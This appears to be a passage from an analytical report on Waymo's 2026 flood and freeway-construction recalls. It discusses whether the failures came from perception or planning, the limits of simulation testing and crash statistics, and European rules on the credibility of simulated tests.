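The May recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The same day, the company restricted driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. Waymo's filing did not include a permanent fix, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing one. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and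 further problems with cars entering flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

The construction-zone recall had a longer history. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating the software on 16 June. It began restoring freeway service on 25 June.

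The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Effective 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

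### Perception or planning?

A perception failure and a planning failure can look identical from outside the car. A car might drive into a closed lane because it failed to detect the cones, or because it detected them but its planner prioritized swerving away from another vehicle.

The flood case looks more like a planning failure, because the car had detected the water and slowed down. But perception could also have contributed. The phrase "potentially untraversable" leaves the depth in doubt, and a car that had measured it correctly might have stopped. Waymo left the cause field blank in its report.

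In the construction recall, Waymo attributes the defect to giving other freeway hazards the wrong priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The Phoenix events were at least partly recognition failures, since Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area events, Waymo gives both possible causes. The June update addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority and making the car slow down when it might be in one. This was a sensible safety measure, but it means that outsiders can't tell from the update which fault was responsible.

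Waymo could separate the causes by replaying each recording with the closed lane marked correctly in the planner's input. If the planner then stayed out of the lane, a perception error caused the event. If it still drove in, better perception alone would not have prevented the event. Lambertenghi and colleagues took this approach with a small car, giving its planner the exact positions of the obstacles.

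### Had Waymo tested these situations?

The recall reports do not describe any tests from before the failures, but other evidence suggests that Waymo's search could at least have covered these situations. About two months before the April flood, the company published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac. The post does not show whether the Driver stopped at the water, and a quiet cul-de-sac differs from the 40 mph road where the defect occurred. Waymo's post on its first 200 million miles gives a police officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the Driver understand. The company later had to recall the cars for not staying stopped when police directed traffic.

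The closed lanes are the clearest case. By October, Waymo already knew about the danger, having investigated at least 13 events, recalled the software and updated the fleet. Its published process requires a repaired Driver to pass tests in the Simulator before release. If Waymo followed that process, the June version passed tests that did not predict what happened in the autumn.

The public documents do not establish why this happened. The Simulator may not have included the kinds of closure that the cars later met, or its cones may have been easier to recognise than real ones. The Critic may have failed to flag a simulated car entering a closed lane. The tests may also have shown some remaining failures that Waymo judged to be an acceptable risk, or a later software change may have undone part of the repair. Of these explanations, only a violation missed by the Critic would directly support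 the worry about shared blind spots. Waymo's acceptance of a known risk would be the only failure of judgement after a successful search.

Waymo could find out by rebuilding the autumn events in the Simulator and running the software the cars used at the time. If the simulated car stays out of the closed lane, the Simulator is missing something. If it drives in and the Critic gives it a good score, the Critic has missed the error. Repeating this for every serious event, whether found by the Critic or by riders, police and other people, would gradually produce the measurement that the worked example lacked.

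### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Despite these recalls, Waymo has a good crash record. After more than 100 million driverless miles, the company reported in its post on the foundation model a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo's figure for all injury-causing crashes, an 82% reduction, is less affected by chance because it includes many less severe crashes. These are the company's own comparisons, but IIHS also found fewer crashes.

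The crash record and the recalls can both be accurate because they measure different things. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane events of October and November, so a comparison of injury crashes would not include any of them.

Such events could be a serious danger to road workers and still barely change the overall injury figures. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it drove about 23 million miles in the 40 days that included the 11 events, or 2.1 million miles per event. If one in 50 events injured somebody, they would cause about 2.6 injuries in 271 million miles. Waymo claims to have avoided 841 injuries over that distance.

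The crash rate also depends on where Waymo allows its cars to drive. Keeping them away from flood-prone roads lowers p(x), the frequency with which they meet flood water, but does not fix the failure. This is a legitimate way to protect people, and it does reduce crashes. But the rate then reflects both the Driver and its restrictions, and it could rise if Waymo lifted them too early.

### Counting what the search prevented

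Fleet data can prove that failures remained after a search. Even one car driving through a closed lane shows that the search, the repair or the decision to release fell short. Data from enough miles can also show how often a known failure occurs and whether it becomes rarer after an update.

We can't tell from the data how many failures the search prevented. Suppose one company starts with 100 faults, fixes 90 before release and leaves 10. Another starts with 20, fixes 10 and also leaves 10. If the remaining faults cause failures equally often on the road, both fleets will have the same failure rate, even though the first search found 90% of the faults and the second only 50%. Comparing Waymo with human drivers doesn't solve this, because the comparison would have to be with Waymo's own software released without the search.

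A company could make it easier to estimate what share of faults its search catches by publishing what the search found before release. If it fixed 90 faults and 10 more later appeared on the road, its search found at most 90% of the faults known so far. Its share of all faults is probably lower, because some may not have appeared yet. The company would also have to count distinct faults rather than incidents. The recall reports include some of the faults that appeared on the road, but not how many the search found before release.

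A direct experiment would be to develop two versions of the Driver from the same starting point, one with the automated search and one without, and compare their failures. Nobody should release the second version on public roads just for the experiment. The company could run both on a test track or with safety drivers, but it would log far fewer miles than the driverless fleet does and might miss the rarest failures.

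### When simulated results count as evidence

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but in Europe and many other countries an authority has to approve a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale. An authority that accepts simulated tests as part of the evidence for approval needs a reason to trust the simulator's results.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, lets manufacturers use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a track or a public road. The manufacturer must show what the simulator can be used for, that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and that its results correlate with those of physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests the regulation requires.

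The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers fully automated vehicles, sets out the proof of credibility in more detail. It asks about five properties:

- *Capability* is what the simulator can do, and the risks of relying on it.
- *Accuracy* is how well it reproduces real data.
- *Correctness* is whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- *Usability* covers the training and experience that its users need.
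- *Fitness for purpose* is whether it suits the vehicle's operating conditions and the safety assessment.

The manufacturer has to document how it manages the software and data, check the code, compare simulated results with physical ones and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The comparison can cover separate parts, such as the sensor and vehicle models, as well as the complete simulator. Comparing the parts separately matters for perception because a simulator can reproduce braking distances accurately and still produce lidar data that is too clean. A broader draft UN regulation for automated driving systems, which a working party approved in January 2026, also makes credibility a condition for using virtual tests.

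These requirements would rule out submitting thousands of simulated passes with no physical comparison, but they set no universal minimum for accuracy. The manufacturer proposes measures and thresholds and has to justify them to the authority. A poor choice could hide a serious weakness, as the overall agreement rate did in the study by Sorokin and colleagues. An authority would learn more from recall, the share of physical failures that the simulator reproduces.

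A credible simulator also needs a sound oracle. Even if the simulator could reproduce a flooded 40 mph road perfectly, the test would still count as a pass if the Critic's criteria required only that the car slow down.
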